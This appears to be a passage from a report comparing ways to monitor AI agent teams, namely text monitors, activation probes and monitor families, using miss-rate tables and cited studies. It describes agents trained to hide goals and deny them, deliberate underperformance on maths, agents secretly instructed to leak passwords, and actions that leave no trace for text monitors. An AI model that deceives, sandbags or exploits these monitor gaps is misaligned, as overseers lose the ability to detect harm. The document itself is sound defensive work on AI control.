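The table shows how the expected misses change under three assumptions. In the third column, the text monitor from another family misses 30% instead of 20%. In the fourth, ten of the 100 harmful actions, six by closed agents and four by open-weight ones, leave no trace in text. In the last, the models that replace the closed ones take 120 harmful actions instead of 60.

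| Layout | Original inputs | Weaker second monitor | Ten without a trace | Worse replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text monitor | 20 | 20 | 28 | 20 |
| Two text monitors, one family | 9.8 | 9.8 | 18.8 | 9.8 |
| Two text monitors, different families | 8.2 | 10.8 | 17.3 | 8.2 |
| Text monitor on everyone, probes on open-weight agents | 14.8 | 14.8 | 19.9 | 14.8 |
| The same, plus a second text monitor on closed agents | 7.7 | 9.3 | 13.5 | 7.7 |
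| Closed models replaced, text monitor and probes on everyone | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 11.2 |

A more independent second monitor that misses 30% is worse than one from the same family that misses 20%. This supports the view that families fail together anyway and a deployer should therefore choose monitors for accuracy. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models as monitors in *AutoMonitor-Bench* and found that those with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms. A monitor that seems more accurate may therefore just be stricter, so the deployer should compare candidates at the same false alarm rate. The study also found that open-weight monitors missed more than closed ones, which makes a cheap open-weight model less attractive as a second monitor.

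The ten actions that leave no trace give an advantage to using only models with readable internals. For example, the reviewer's dishonest approval of a fix can read exactly like an honest one. Text monitors miss all ten, regardless of how many monitors there are or which model families they come from. The calculation assumes that probes miss only 15% of these actions, which may be too generous. But even if probes missed all ten, full probe coverage would leave 16.3 misses, slightly fewer than with two text monitors from different families.

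Hollinsworth and colleagues provide some evidence that probes can detect such cases. They used eight copies of a Qwen model trained to pursue hidden goals and deny having them, seven trained by other researchers and one they trained themselves. They compared the copies' false denials with honest denials of goals the copies didn't have. Probes separated the two with an AUROC of at least 0.90 for five of the eight copies. The worst result, 0.63, was for a copy trained to underperform deliberately at mathematics, although the researchers suspect that this copy did not always "believe" it had the goal. All of these lies were answers to direct questions, so the test is weaker evidence that probes would detect an agent silently approving a bad fix.

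The case for keeping the closed models and checking them from outside is stronger if their replacements behave worse. If the replacements take twice as many harmful actions as the closed agents, more of those actions go undetected with probes on every agent than with two text monitors on the original team. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences between models than that. It tested agents on office tasks in which each screen looked harmless but the combination was dangerous, such as booking a 40 °C hot tub for a client whose record showed that she was pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Claude and GPT models did the harmful thing in at most 3.6% of runs, while the general-purpose Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models did it in 17.5–91.6%.

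Even the smallest gap between those two groups is nearly fivefold. If the replacements took 300 harmful actions instead of 60, probes on every agent would leave 23.8 misses, more than the original team had with one text monitor. But the agents in this test were careless, not malicious, and some of the closed models were safe partly because they did less. Three of the five Claude and GPT configurations completed only 24–66% of the harmless versions of the tasks, while the general-purpose models from the other group completed at least 92%.

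Other tests found gaps of different sizes. *ActBench* (2026) ran different models in the same agent software and scored how well they resisted attacks. A higher score means less evidence that an attack worked. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.716 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.045, though they were about equally useful on harmless tasks. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), 11 closed models correctly abstained only 9.4 percentage points more often than six open-weight ones. The company therefore needs to test the particular models it would switch to.

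### How realistic the miss rates are

Miss rates of 20% and 15% are probably too low for a monitor that flags only 1% of harmless actions. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested monitors at that false-alarm rate in BashArena, where some agents had secret instructions to do things like download malware or leak passwords. The table shows the share of harmful steps each monitor caught.

| Agent's model | Claude Haiku 5.5 reading text | Agent's own model reading text | Probe |
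|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35% | 42% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 51% | No usable threshold | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 48% | 76% | 92% |

A third text monitor, GPT-6.1 Sol, had no usable threshold for any of the agents, because it gave too many harmless steps the highest possible score or its provider blocked them. Every step after the first harmful one counts as harmful, so the catch rates may understate how often a monitor would notice an attack at some point. But the researchers set the thresholds on the same steps they used for scoring, which makes all the monitors look better. The agents also had explicit instructions to misbehave, so the probes may partly have detected those instructions.

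If text monitors miss 65% and probes miss 27%, as in the Qwen row, and the correlations stay the same, two text monitors from different families leave about 48 misses. So does one text monitor with probes on only the open-weight agents. Extending the probes to all five agents leaves 23. Probes can therefore make up for covering only two of the five agents when they are much better than the text monitors, but not with the original inputs.

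The correlations are just as uncertain. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of GPT, Claude and Grok judges had an average correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench. At that level, two text monitors from different families would leave 13 misses instead of the 8.2 in the original example. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the errors of a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. The study was small, but it is another reason not to assume that a second family will lower the correlation to 0.26.

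A probe may also add nothing to a good text monitor. In one of Gao's tests, monitors had to predict whether an agent would follow a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. At the threshold meant to give 10% false alarms, a monitor that combined text and activations caught the same harmful cases as one that used only text. In another test, on recognising high-stakes requests, the combination caught 64% and text alone caught 38%. However, the text monitor in that test was a simple word-based classifier.

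### What to measure on a real team

The figures are mainly useful for finding which measurements would change the decision. For each input, the table shows the value at which the ranking in the example reverses if the other inputs stay the same.

| What to measure | Where the ranking reverses |
|---|---|
| Share of harmful actions taken by open-weight agents | Above 91%, probes on those agents alone beat a second text monitor from another family on everyone |
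| Miss rate of the text monitor from another family | Above 26%, a second monitor from the first family (missing 20%) is better |
| Error correlation between text monitor and probe | Above 0.36, two text monitors from different families beat probes on everyone |
| Harmful actions by the replacement models | Above 77 instead of 60, two text monitors from different families on the original team beat probes on everyone |

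The third row is the most worrying for anyone who wants to replace the closed models. Gorbett and colleagues did not report the correlation, which is assumed here to be 0.28. An increase of less than 0.1 would be enough to remove the advantage of full probe coverage over a second text monitor.

The company can measure most of these inputs by planting harmful actions, as suggested earlier. It should do this separately for each agent, because a monitor may be better at reading the coder's work than the planner's. To test the replacement models, it can run both versions of the team on the same tasks, including some with malicious bug reports, and count how often each does harm and how often each finishes the work.

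The company would need about 5,000 planted actions for each pair of monitors to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a joint miss rate of 9.8% from one of 8.2%. Distinguishing 14.8% from 8.2% would take only about 360. Few deployers could justify the larger test just to choose a monitor's family, but the smaller one is enough to detect a serious gap in coverage.

Setting the threshold also requires harmless examples. Gao calculates that a deployer needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks to be 95% confident that a threshold flags no more than 5% of such tasks. For a limit of 1%, the same formula gives 299 tasks. Ten actions from one bug fix don't count as ten independent tasks.

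Even a carefully set threshold can fail on new tasks. In Gao's test with the malicious instructions, thresholds meant to flag at most 10% of harmless cases flagged 18.7–20.0% of them. A probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. The company should check its thresholds on tasks it did not use to set them, and check them again whenever its log records that a developer has changed a model.
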